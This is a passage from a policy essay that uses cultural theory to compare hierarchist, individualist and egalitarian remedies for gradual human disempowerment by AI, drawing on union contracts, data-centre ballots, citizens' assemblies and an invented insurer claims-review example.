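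A company's incentives depend heavily on who pays for its agent. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, book travel and give financial guidance. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it could profit if Muse nudged people towards advertisers' products, although there is no evidence that Muse does this. Meta and the company Sierra are also developing Poppy, a technical standard for how an agent identifies itself, gets a customer's permission and deals with businesses.

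A user can authorise an agent, however, without knowing whose interests shaped its advice. For an agent to serve its user's interests, the law would probably have to give its provider duties like those of a lawyer or trustee, and users would need to be able to move the agent's memory to a competitor. Users would also need someone to compensate them when the agent fails. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan has warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

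### Owning a share of AI

A customer's threat to leave a company works only if the customer has money to spend elsewhere. Most people get their money from wages, so if wages fall, individualists need to find people another source of purchasing power, and their natural choice is ownership. People who held shares in companies that use AI, through pension funds or employee schemes, would receive part of the profits that replaced their wages. They could also vote their shares, or sell them without anyone's permission.

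Markets alone will not spread ownership widely, because people with no savings cannot buy shares. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own most of the shares. A state would have to step in at least once, either by giving every citizen shares outright or by holding them in a public fund and paying dividends. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, but in 2016 its governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis. People who owned their shares outright would be safer from such cuts, though some would sell early and end up with nothing.

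Taxes on AI revenue are further from the individualist answer. Kulveit and colleagues list them as a way to redistribute money and subsidise human participation in important sectors, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a measure sacrifices, the more companies gain by avoiding it. If only some countries adopt it, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence.

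An individualist might begin by removing the state's bias against human workers. Employers pay social security contributions for their workers and must follow minimum-wage and safety rules, but they face few equivalent costs when they use AI, so part of AI's price advantage comes from government policy. Cutting taxes on labour would reduce that advantage without anyone having to estimate the value of human influence, though it would not help for long if AI kept getting cheaper.

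### When competition itself drives delegation

All these remedies rely on competition, which is what pushes people out in the argument for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and colleagues, who write in a study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Portability could speed this up, since customers who can switch easily will leave sooner if human oversight makes a firm slow or expensive.

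Prices also reflect errors but not lost influence. When software makes a correct decision, nobody has a claim for damages, however little say people have left. Liability could even reward firms for removing people, once AI makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers who can overrule it. AI lawsuits in the United States rose 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. Patents, copyright and personal injuries such as misuse of data each account for 10% to 12% of them. Courts know how to value such claims, but it is hard to imagine how they would set damages for a town that had lost its influence over its employers.

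Individualists reply that a monopoly protected by the state is the larger danger. In a competitive market, a patient who wants a human doctor can look for one and pay extra. If a government department or a protected monopolist hands medical decisions to AI, the patient has nowhere else to go. Licensing and audits might create such monopolies by keeping competitors out. Individualists also argue that dispersed ownership preserves people's influence, because many would still have money to withhold even when nobody needs their work.

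This reply deals well with concentration of influence but less well with delegation, because shareholders who live on dividends would have a reason to want firms to automate every decision. Ownership may not preserve influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting with most of the advantages. An individualist can answer that the aristocrats owned the wrong asset, and that shares across the whole economy would have grown with the factories. That may be right, but shares have value only while a state enforces the owners' claims, and the state might have less reason to enforce them once it no longer needs the owners' labour.

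Trial and error also requires that people can undo their errors. A company can drop a bad supplier within months, but bringing back human decision-makers would be much harder once their skills had gone. Nobody would have seen the shortage coming from rising wages, because nobody had been hiring these people.

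## The egalitarian answer: voice for those affected and resistance to concentrated power

Hierarchists and individualists mostly accept that companies will keep bringing AI into work and public life, and they argue about how to supervise it or make companies pay for its mistakes. Egalitarians ask who agreed to it. A few companies are changing how people earn a living, learn and get their news, and hardly any of those people had a say. Egalitarians would consider this wrong even if the software never made a mistake, because good results don't take away people's right to govern their common life.

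Egalitarians want the people affected to help define the problem, to be able to refuse, and to share control of whatever goes ahead. They don't think a right to leave is enough. A customer can change banks, but if every large employer uses the same screening software, a job applicant can't avoid it by applying elsewhere. She needs a say in how it works, and she is unlikely to get one on her own.

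A city planning project illustrates why it matters who defines the problem. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes how researchers interviewed 28 people, had 12 raters score 20 streets for inclusiveness, and trained a model that they ran on about 45,000 street images. The participants associated inclusiveness with accessibility, safety, acceptance and belonging. Photographs show little of this, so the model can give high scores to streets that merely look attractive and still pass its accuracy tests.

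### Being consulted and being able to block

Suppose a council wants software to rank applicants for social housing. It can ask tenants for their views and give them no further role. It can let them help choose the criteria, or let them make a particular decision, such as how much weight to give to overcrowding. It can also give them the power to halt the software under agreed conditions, or a right of appeal that obliges a named official to answer them. Mushkani treats these as different degrees of authority, and doesn't count a workshop as authority unless its conclusions are binding or somebody has to respond to them.

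By this standard, most attempts to involve the public in AI have been consultations. The best-known early one was Collective Constitutional AI, run in 2023 by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. They recruited a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults, who proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. Anthropic then trained a test model on the rules that won broad support. About half of these rules overlapped with Anthropic's existing ones. The test model showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's rules and was as good at language and mathematics.

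Little of this reached the models people use. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. Its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, asking about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules in response. Each company framed its own exercise and decided which answers to use.

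A government can turn the answers into law. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, inviting people to discuss online deception, including adverts in which AI-generated celebrities promoted fake investments. It chose about 450 of the volunteers to reflect the population, and they deliberated online in small groups. They wanted large platforms to check who was paying for adverts, and a law passed that summer requires this. The participants could not have forced the government to act, though, and the law was probably easier to pass because almost nobody defends fraud.

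Even a careful exercise can lose much of what people said. In another of Mushkani's cases, 30 community organisations took part in a two-year project to teach an image generator what good public spaces look like. Participants suggested 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including comfort and accessibility. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers reduced these to one preference per pair by majority vote. People favoured the resulting model over the original more often than the reverse, but they were often neutral. A neutral answer might mean that one image looked safer and the other more welcoming, and the training method could not use that information.

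Mushkani concludes that an AI system can reflect many people's preferences while those people have no say over its categories, the voting rule or later changes. The cases come from Mushkani's own earlier projects, and the paper offers them as illustrations, not proof. But Anthropic and OpenAI fit the same pattern, since both collected preferences without giving up any control.

### Union agreements

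Unions can do more than advise, because their members can stop work. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the agreement that followed, studios could still use AI, but they could not require writers to use it, had to tell them when material was AI-generated, and could not use such material to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Dockworkers on the US east and Gulf coasts won a stricter contract after a three-day strike in October 2024. The contract runs until 2030, bars full automation, and protects jobs when employers bring in partly automated cranes.

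These agreements give workers some control over which tasks are delegated to machines. But they protect only the workers they cover, and only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. They also expire, so a union has to win the same protections again when the software is more capable.

German works councils, which employees elect, have a more durable right. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce software that could monitor staff, and if the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. This right comes from law rather than the threat of a strike, and that legal basis may matter more once software can do the strikers' work. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers also hold half the seats on the supervisory board, although the chair, whom shareholders normally choose, can break ties.

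### Local votes on data centres

Americans who oppose data centres have a different source of power, because local governments control land use. On 3 November 2026 voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, as Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved five full bans and twelve partial ones. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts or use more than half a million gallons of water a day. However, nine of the 41 measures were non-binding.

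Opponents do stop data center projects. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community pressure ended 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

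The effect on the supply of computing power has been small so far. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined more than 300 local moratoriums and found that they would probably delay only three projects. These account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in those areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. SemiAnalysis's Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) explain in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that most of the other projects already had protections or would not need the suspended approval until the moratorium had expired. They consider state action a bigger threat. Texas, where they expect nearly 30% of the new American capacity in 2028, froze some environmental permits in September.

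In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) reports that voters' stated concerns include electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. A local veto suits these concerns, but it gives people little influence over what AI does. Employers in a town that keeps out a data centre can still screen job applicants with software running elsewhere. If data centres became much harder to build everywhere, the companies that already own them might gain, because their rivals could not catch up.

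### A lawsuit to stop new models

A court could block far more than a town can. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. They accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They also say the threat from AI has forced them to divert resources from other work, which matters because private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property.

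Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm. This argument is close to the precautionary rule egalitarians favour.

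Even if the suit succeeds, it has two weaknesses as a remedy for gradual disempowerment. Four organisations chose to bring it and a judge will decide it, so the public gets no more say than before. An order against new models would also leave employers free to replace people with existing ones. A long pause could still give unions and legislatures time to act, and the threat of one might make the companies more willing to negotiate.

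### Assemblies with binding power

Workers can bargain over jobs and towns can vote on land, but neither has much control over how AI affects what people believe and want. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that this cultural loss is the most dangerous part of gradual disempowerment because it is hard to notice. People who lose their jobs know it, but people whose tastes and opinions have formed around recommendations and conversations with chatbots experience them as their own. Sahoo therefore considers boycotts, public comment and elections insufficient, since they depend on people noticing that something is wrong. This may overstate the problem, because people have complained about addictive social media for years. But they complained only after billions of others had joined, which supports Sahoo's case for acting early.

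Sahoo proposes permanent citizens' assemblies with binding authority. A lottery would select the members, with guaranteed places for groups such as indigenous communities and linguistic minorities. Independent advisers would support the members. Regulators would have to follow the assemblies' priorities, subject to court review. Companies would need permission before releasing a new class of product that affects culture.

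The assembly would also decide how to weight the parts of an index of human influence over culture. One part is the share of people's social time that they spend with other people instead of AI. If people spent 15 hours a week with each other and five with AI, the share would be 0.75. If any part of the index fell by more than a set amount within a year, regulators would have to investigate, and the companies would bear the burden of proof.

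Time is a crude measure of influence, since an hour with a language tutor probably changes a person's values less than an hour with a trusted companion. Early permission is also meant to protect people's judgement before AI has shaped it, which is no longer possible for the chatbots and recommendation systems they already use.

### Delay, representation and the cost of refusal

Sahoo's assemblies would work in 18-month cycles, which Sahoo accepts is slower than AI moves. Making new products wait for permission solves this by slowing AI down to the assembly's pace. Egalitarians would approve, because they think the public shouldn't have to hurry to meet a company's launch date. But the decision also affects patients waiting for a better diagnostic tool. Mushkani suggests making provisional decisions, recording the objections and agreeing on what would reopen the question. That could work well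 for software that a council can switch off, but less well once an employer has dismissed the people who used to do the job.

It is also hard to decide who should have a voice. A thousand Americans could not speak for Claude's users in other countries. When towns vote on their own water and electricity, the patients or students elsewhere who might have used the computing power have no vote. Mushkani adds that communities tire of repeated requests for unpaid advice. Egalitarians would choose participants by lottery, pay them and provide translation. They would also point out that company boards currently make many of these decisions for everyone. Hierarchists can answer that elected legislatures already represent more people than an assembly of a few hundred could. That answer is weaker in the United States because Congress has so far not regulated AI, as Swenson notes.

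The evidence is mixed on whether people who can veto a new technology will do so, though individualists take the November votes as confirmation that they will. Barkin and colleagues looked at the 20 nominees for governor in ten states with a lot of planned construction. Nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions, such as making developers pay for the infrastructure they need, with the parties about evenly split. Developers have begun to offer credits towards household electricity bills, and Amazon and Google have started to move away from non-disclosure agreements. The dockworkers also accepted some new machinery. People often use the power to block a technology to bargain over it, but they get better terms only if the other side believes they might refuse.

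Egalitarians complain that companies use participation for show. They would settle in advance who must respond to the participants and what the participants can stop. But giving an assembly real power also gives organised interests a reason to take it over, and Sahoo concedes that rotating members and publishing proceedings may not stop them. A community might also freely vote to let AI do more. Sahoo thinks others must respect that choice while preserving the community's ability to change course, and admits that this leaves the tension unresolved. People can lose influence through delegation they agreed to, so their vote protects them only while they can reverse it.

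## The case for combining all the views

The hierarchical, individualist and egalitarian answers each leave something out. Compulsory human review does little about the power of AI companies, courts cannot easily put a price on lost influence, and requiring an assembly's permission delays patients as well as companies. Cultural theorists would expect such gaps in any policy built on a single solidarity, and they argue that a policy must respond to every solidarity to last. They developed this argument for environmental and social policy, so it does not depend on facts about AI.

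Thompson and Verweij set out the argument in 2004, and Verweij and colleagues restated it in 2006. It has three premises:

1. Each solidarity preserves some experience and wisdom that the others miss.
2. Each expresses how a large number of people think they should live with one another and with nature, so a government that excludes it loses legitimacy.
3. Each undermines itself without the others.

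Verweij and colleagues conclude that successful policies combine all four perspectives. In the summary of their 2006 book, they go as far as to claim that governance failure "inevitably results" each time a collective decision excludes one of them.

According to cultural theory, people are unlikely to persuade each other by argument alone, because their premises come from the way they organise. Thompson's *Cultural Theory, Climate Change and Clumsiness* illustrates this with a joke by the clergyman Sydney Smith, who saw two women quarrelling across an Edinburgh street, each from her own house, and said they would never agree because they were "arguing from different premises".

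### Three stories about climate change

Thompson and Verweij retell the climate debate of the early 2000s as three stories, each with a villain, heroes and a moral, to show what each solidarity notices. Fatalists have no story, because anyone who argued publicly for a policy would no longer be a fatalist.

In the egalitarian story, rich countries consume far too much. Egalitarians blame an economy devoted to profit and growth, which they say damages both forests and weaker people. They want rich countries to cut their emissions deeply, and they want people to live more simply and make decisions locally.

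Hierarchists see emissions as a commons problem and blame a lack of global planning. They therefore think governments must take expert advice, agree on who will cut how much and by when, and impose the agreement on everyone within their borders.

Individualists think the concern about climate change is unwarranted. They argue that the science is uncertain, that a world with more carbon dioxide might grow more food, and that the money spent on preventing climate change could do more good elsewhere. They also expect inventors to make clean energy cheap soon if nobody interferes.

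Thompson and Verweij consider all three stories plausible but incomplete, because each concentrates on the parts of the problem that its own way of organising could solve. More research does not settle the dispute, because the parties also disagree about what counts as evidence. Egalitarians distrust economic theory, and individualists dismiss talk of a living planet as amateur science. In a note, Thompson and Verweij limit their tolerance of competing views by excluding policies that would require water to flow uphill, though they accept that the boundary between settled and disputable facts can move.

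In the climate debate, individualists doubted that people were warming the planet, but by 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called human influence "unequivocal". Individualists also expected renewable energy to become cheap, and the cost of solar power fell by more than 80% in the 2010s, helped by government subsidies that many of them had opposed. So people can be wrong about a problem and still be right about part of the remedy. This supports the claim that the supporters of each solidarity see something the others miss, though it is no reason to accept everything they believe.

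The stories also change. In Thompson's account of the same debate in the mid-1990s, individualists accepted that climate change was important and wanted prices to reflect the scarcity of natural resources, while hierarchists blamed population growth in poor countries. Someone's solidarity in a given setting is therefore a better guide to the kind of remedy they will trust than to the exact policy they will support.

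### What exclusion costs

The claim about legitimacy is partly practical. In a democracy, people whom the government ignores will eventually force their way into the decision, and by then everyone may be too angry to negotiate. Thompson's example is the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure that Shell planned to sink in the deep Atlantic in 1995. The British government had approved the plan. Greenpeace then landed a helicopter on the structure as it was being towed out, many German motorists stopped buying Shell's petrol, and Shell abandoned the plan. After long negotiations with Greenpeace, sections of the structure became part of a Norwegian ferry terminal.

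The practical case for combining the views gives a government a reason to listen to people who can cause trouble. Motorists could hurt Shell because Shell needed their money. Thompson and Verweij also give a democratic reason for listening, which would apply even to people with no leverage, but it won't persuade a government that doesn't care about democracy.

### Why each solidarity needs the others

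Markets are the clearest case of mutual dependence. Traders need their contracts enforced, and competition does not do this, so individualists depend on the courts and officials of a hierarchy. The winners of competition can also become rich enough to stop others competing. Thompson and Verweij think markets therefore need egalitarian groups to notice the growing inequality and protest about it, and a hierarchy to redistribute enough to keep competition fair.

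In a hierarchy, officials whom nobody challenges tend towards corruption, arbitrary decisions and tunnel vision, and they stop having new ideas. Individualists and egalitarians both distrust central control and insist on transparency, which helps keep officials honest.

A purely egalitarian group has no leader or vote to settle an argument, so its members can only keep talking until they all agree. As a result, the group may become paralysed or expel its dissenters. It may also stay poor, because it forbids activities that would make some members richer than others. Hierarchy offers ways to settle conflicts, such as promoting people or moving them sideways, and individualism offers some respect for those who disagree.

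Fatalism fits this scheme badly. Thompson and Verweij argue that the other three solidarities all need a little of it. Hierarchies need people who accept orders, egalitarian groups need victims to be indignant about, and markets need customers who put up with bad deals. But they admit in a note that fatalism does not need the others, since low trust can breed more low trust indefinitely, as in a poverty trap. The premise therefore holds for three solidarities at most. Their argument is also a strange reason to include fatalism in a policy, because people's resignation may be useful to those in charge without being good for the people who are resigned. A better answer to fatalists would be evidence that acting is worth the effort.

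### Fourteen ways to leave someone out

The law professor Michael Shapiro coined the term "clumsy institution" in 1988. According to Thompson and Beck (2014), in *Coping with change*, Shapiro was writing about how the United States chooses its Supreme Court justices, and wanted to point out the good sense in a process that looks messy. Cultural theorists borrowed the term. Thompson and Beck say a clumsy institution requires accessibility, meaning that every solidarity gets a hearing, and responsiveness, meaning that the others reply.

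A policy can include or omit each of the four solidarities, which gives 16 possible combinations. One includes none of them, one includes all four, and the other 14 include some but not all. Of those 14, four include one solidarity, six include two and four include three. If fatalists never speak, the three active solidarities give seven non-empty combinations, six of which leave out at least one active solidarity.

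In January 2009 Matthew Taylor, then chief executive of the RSA, a British social reform charity, gave examples of arrangements that drew on one, two or three solidarities. His example of one was the unrestrained individualism that dominated London's financial district, which had just collapsed. His example of two was the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which hierarchists and egalitarians supported but which offered individualists little. (Thompson and Verweij had declared the treaty dead in 2004, some months before Russia's ratification allowed it to take effect.) His example of three was a typical public service, which has ranks, staff who believe in serving the public, and a good deal of resignation, but makes little use of individual initiative.

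Taylor thinks arrangements with three solidarities can be "reasonably stable", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that exclusion inevitably brings failure. The count measures how many ways there are to leave someone out, but not how much harm each does. It also records each group as simply included or excluded, so a policy that gave egalitarians one poorly attended meeting might be classed as complete.

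### Compromise, consensus and lists of measures

Consensus requires people to agree on what the problem is and what to do about it. A clumsy solution requires less agreement, because people can support the same measure for different reasons. Thompson, in *Understanding Environmental Values*, gives the example of eating lower on the food chain, which broadly means eating less meat. An individualist might do it for health and personal success, and an egalitarian to save the planet and reduce inequality.

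Clumsy solutions are also supposed to be better than compromises. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences says that in a classic compromise, every side gains overall but gives up something valuable to its opponents. Thompson and Beck say that in a clumsy solution, each side gets more of what it wants than it would have got by imposing its own plan.

Their example is Arsenal, a London football club that wanted to demolish two streets of houses to enlarge its stadium. Residents fought the plan and made it impossible. After other sites had proved unsuitable, two surveyors who supported the club found a triangle of under-used land that nobody had noticed before. It lay between railway lines less than half a mile away, and the council already owned it. The club got its 60,000 seats, the council kept the club in the borough and gained thousands of new homes, and the residents kept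 their streets.

It was also lucky that the site existed. Without such an option, people still have to give things up, and a clumsy solution is hard to tell from a compromise. *Compromise not consensus* (Scolobig, Thompson and Linnerooth-Bayer, 2016) describes a series of meetings in Nocera Inferiore, a town in southern Italy, where selected residents discussed how to reduce landslide risk. Experts drew up options to match the residents' different perspectives, and the residents arrived at a joint recommendation. The researchers call it a compromise, so the distinction seems less clear in practice than in theory.

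A list with something for everyone is not a clumsy solution unless its designers have also responded to each group's objections. A government could put a new regulator, a tax cut and a public consultation into one bill without anyone having answered anyone else's objections. Such a list is likely to be unstable because, as Thompson points out, each solidarity's problem consists largely of the other two's solutions. Individualists, for example, will see the new regulator as part of what is wrong. The designers could respond by changing the rules so that small firms could afford to comply, or by explaining why the rules could not be changed.

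### Three routes to a clumsy solution

Each active solidarity has its own idea of how to reach a clumsy solution. Egalitarians favour open deliberation, in which everybody affected talks on equal terms until they find something all can accept. They think nobody should have better information or more rhetorical skill than the rest, or pursue private interests.

Hierarchists doubt that ordinary people know enough, or mean well enough, to balance four views. They want officials and scientists to listen carefully to the public, separate the good arguments from the bad, and then design the solution themselves.

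Individualists would rely on checks and balances. If the rules force rivals to answer each other's accusations, a workable policy that nobody planned may emerge, even if the rivals don't agree about anything.

Thompson and Verweij maintain that none of these routes will succeed on its own, though they do not explain why in detail. Presumably each route has the weaknesses of the solidarity that favours it. Open deliberation could go on indefinitely, particularly if the participants really do argue from different premises. Experts who listen still decide which arguments are good, and may prefer those that resemble their own. An adversarial contest needs somebody to write and enforce its rules, and it favours whoever can pay for the best advocates. The Italian meetings combined two of the routes, since experts prepared the options and residents deliberated over them.

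It is less clear who should choose the combination. Thompson observes that people who disagree about policy also disagree about democracy. Hierarchists want elected guardians to decide, individualists want government to protect their freedom to carry out their own plans, and egalitarians want everyone to take part directly. Fatalists think it makes no difference whom they vote for. Thompson and Verweij answer that democracy is the continuing contest between these models, and they find it hard to see how an undemocratic regime could produce clumsy solutions. In *Messy institutions for wicked problems*, Ney and Verweij (2015) later used cultural theory to examine the many procedures others have proposed for organising dialogue among people with these different views.

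Any of the routes would require governments to change their habits. Policy analysts usually learn to agree on one definition of the problem, separate facts from values, measure everything on one scale and choose the option that scores best. Thompson and Beck would add "do not" to each of these instructions, because following them together silences all but one of the parties. But without a common scale, an official has no simple way to show that a policy is worth its cost. Steve Rayner, who co-wrote the 2006 article, acknowledged in lecture notes quoted by Solving for Pattern's *Clumsy solutions to wicked problems* (2013) that politicians would find clumsiness a "hard sell", since voters and the media expect them to fix things.

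### Does the conclusion follow?

If all three premises are true, each solidarity is partly right in general, but it may still have nothing useful to contribute to a particular decision. The argument about mutual dependence has the same gap, because it concerns whole societies. A society can have courts, markets and protest groups without involving all of them in every policy.

Thompson and Verweij could reply that social life is fractal, so a single policy needs the same mixture as a whole society. But their theory assumes this. Even if all four solidarities are present in every organisation, that doesn't mean each one improves every decision the organisation makes.

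Cultural theorists such as Thompson and Beck reserve clumsy solutions for "wicked" problems, a term from the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber for problems that people cannot agree how to define and for which every attempted solution creates new difficulties. They count climate change as wicked and the hole in the ozone layer as "tame", meaning that ordinary methods could deal with it. In practice, they usually identify a wicked problem by looking for contradictory definitions that do not converge once policymakers start work. Gradual disempowerment would probably qualify, since hierarchists see the problem as unsupervised delegation, individualists as protected monopolies, and egalitarians as a lack of consent.

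This test has two drawbacks. Policymakers can apply it only after they have started, and disagreement may persist because somebody profits from it. Tobacco companies spent decades funding doubt about the dangers of smoking, and the length of that dispute was not evidence that their position had any merit.

The argument also doesn't establish how much of each view a policy needs. Thompson and Verweij write that egalitarianism needs "at least minimal doses" of the other solidarities, and a minimal dose might be very small. A policy could consist almost entirely of regulation, with a little competition and a short consultation, and still meet that condition. Including everyone also doesn't guarantee that a policy will last. In the RSA's *The voices in your head offering solutions* (2015), Taylor describes clumsy solutions as "always fragile", because one or two of the solidarities tend to become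 dominant and drive the rest into opposition. In an earlier RSA post (2009), Taylor advised letting the supporters of each view develop its own strengths, since they then depend less on attacking the others.

The best reply to these objections is that nobody knows in advance which view a decision can do without. The people who would judge a view unnecessary usually hold a rival one, so they find it hard to notice what they are missing. Arsenal and the council had no reason to think that angry residents would lead them to a better site. Courts hear both sides for a similar reason, without assuming that each is half right.

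This reply succeeds, but it defends a weaker conclusion than the one in the book. It supports hearing and answering every solidarity, not giving each one a share of the final measures. The theory's proponents have described clumsiness both ways. In 2004 Thompson and Verweij described its essence as all the voices being "heard, and responded to by the others", whereas Verweij and colleagues wrote in 2006 of policies that "creatively combine all opposing perspectives". Under the weaker version, a government may reject what individualists or egalitarians propose, but it owes them a reason that addresses their objection.

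Thompson and Verweij offer no formula for how much weight each solidarity should get, and would distrust anyone who offered one. They quote the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who wrote that every situation calls for its own policy. In practice the parties would have to bargain over the weights, and the outcome would depend heavily on what each could withhold.

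## What a combined policy for AI would look like

The British social scientist Perri 6 applied cultural theory to AI three years before Thompson and Verweij published their general case for clumsiness. In *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001), he argued that machines could now make socially significant decisions on their own, and that people had to settle which decisions to delegate to them. He called for clumsy regulation of these machines, using "regulation" to cover everything from consumer information and codes of ethics for designers to statutory controls. Individualists could accept the consumer information, while hierarchists would want the statutory controls as well.

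He dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a myth but took accountability seriously. In *Ethics, regulation and the new artificial intelligence, part II* (2001), he asked how independently a system must decide before people no longer know whether to treat it as a tool or an agent. He thought this uncertainty often lay behind public fear of AI. Mary Douglas had similarly argued in the 1960s that people tend to see danger in things that fall between familiar categories.

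### Who answers for a machine's decision

Perri 6 distinguished four levels of accountability. A decision-maker may have to give an account of a decision, accept responsibility for it, act under a mandate that someone else can revoke, or face a sanction. For example, a claims officer at an insurance company who refuses a claim has to explain why in a letter and admit it if she was wrong. Her manager can take away her authority to decide claims and, in a bad case, dismiss her.

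An AI agent doing the same work can write the letter, though its explanation may not describe how it reached the decision. The agent owns nothing, so it can't compensate anybody and a fine wouldn't affect it. A person or a company therefore has to take the responsibility and the sanctions. The insurer can revoke the agent's mandate by switching it off, but this becomes harder over time because it requires someone else who is able to decide the claims.

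Perri 6 also saw a trade-off between individualist autonomy and hierarchical control. If the insurer gives its agent a fixed list of rules, auditors can check the agent easily, but it will handle unusual claims badly. If the insurer lets the agent find its own methods, it might handle those claims better, but nobody will know in advance what it will do. A policy that only balances autonomy and control leaves out the question egalitarians care about most, which is whether claimants agreed to have a machine judge them.

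It would also be hard to find one trusted body to strike that balance. Perri 6 had earlier written a study of robot ethics for a computer company, and *Study offers glimpse of robotic future* (Lyons, 2000) reported the results of an accompanying survey. Of 1,001 people in the UK, 25% named academics as the body they would most trust to monitor new technology, and only 14% would trust the computer industry. Nearly half said they would trust the government least. The study's 15 principles included monitoring AI's economic effects and compensating for changes in the demand for human labour, so part of today's debate goes back to at least 2000.

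### Sorting the remedies for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues don't use cultural theory, but most of the remedies they list are easy to sort by solidarity.

The hierarchical proposals are the most numerous and the most specific. Besides compulsory human oversight, they include limits on AI's autonomy in particular domains, restrictions on AI owning assets or taking part in markets, and a requirement that people be able to understand what AI systems produce. Most of the proposed measurements are hierarchical too. Governments could track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still follow it. Kulveit and colleagues also want research into the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, which correspond to the hierarchist's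 idea of a safe limit.

The AI delegates that bargain on people's behalf and the prediction markets fit the individualist view, but the list has nothing on liability, competition between AI companies or wider share ownership, which individualists would also look for. Taxes on AI revenue combine hierarchy and egalitarianism, since a hierarchy has to collect them and egalitarians would welcome the redistribution.

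Egalitarians have little voice in the policies that Kulveit and colleagues propose. These include more representative democratic processes and social norms against AI that is too autonomous or unaccountable, but neither would let the people affected by a particular system refuse it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, because it could leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. An egalitarian would reply that officials are exposed to the same changes.

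Sahoo's binding assemblies are a later attempt to fill this gap. Sahoo argues that rules reflecting only the values of technologically dominant groups would make society more fragile, as losing species does to an ecosystem. This argument applies the egalitarian view of nature to culture, and it resembles what cultural theorists say about policies built on a single solidarity.

Fatalists get almost nothing. The proposal that comes closest to addressing them is Kulveit and colleagues' call to make institutions "more robust to human obsolescence". They don't explain the phrase, but it could mean protecting people who have no leverage left.

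Sorting the remedies shows who has been left out, but the parts of a combined policy also need to make up for each other's weaknesses. Two invented cases, one about delegation and one about concentration of influence, show how that might work.

### Delegation: an insurer replaces its claims reviewers

Insurers already use AI widely. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 American states, in which 84% said they used AI or machine learning. The case discussed here uses made-up figures, given in pounds to distinguish them from the real ones.

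Suppose an insurer pays people £40 to review each claim, and an AI agent could do it for £2. The people wrongly deny 1% of claims, and the agent would wrongly deny 3%. Each wrong denial costs the claimant £1,000. Switching to the agent would save the insurer £38 per claim but raise the average harm to claimants from £10 to £30 per claim.

Even if the insurer had to pay for all the extra harm, it would still gain £18 per claim, so it would delegate. An individualist may see nothing wrong with this. If every victim receives full compensation, claimants are no worse off and premiums can fall.

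But most victims never complain. If they pursue only one wrong denial in ten, the insurer pays £2 of the extra £20. Suppose policyholders run a claimants' body, funded by a levy on insurers, that helps people pursue half of the wrong denials. The insurer then pays £10.

| Share of wrong denials that claimants pursue | Extra compensation per claim | Insurer's gain from using the agent | Error rate above which the agent no longer pays |
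|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | £2 | £36 | 39% |
| Half | £10 | £28 | 8.6% |
| All | £20 | £18 | 4.8% |

The insurer delegates in every row, but the claimants' body changes how often an agent can wrongly refuse claims before the insurer loses money on it. When people pursue one wrong denial in ten, the insurer could profit from an agent that wrongly refused more than a third of all claims. When they pursue half, it would lose money on any agent that wrongly refused more than about one claim in twelve.

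A figure as low as one in ten is realistic. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace. Many of those denials were probably correct, so people may have contested a larger share of the wrong ones. But in a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal, and just 40% believed they had a right to an outside review. A claimants' body could at least tell people about that right. Individualists might prefer the AI tools that now write appeal letters for patients, which could raise the share of wrong denials that people contest without a levy.

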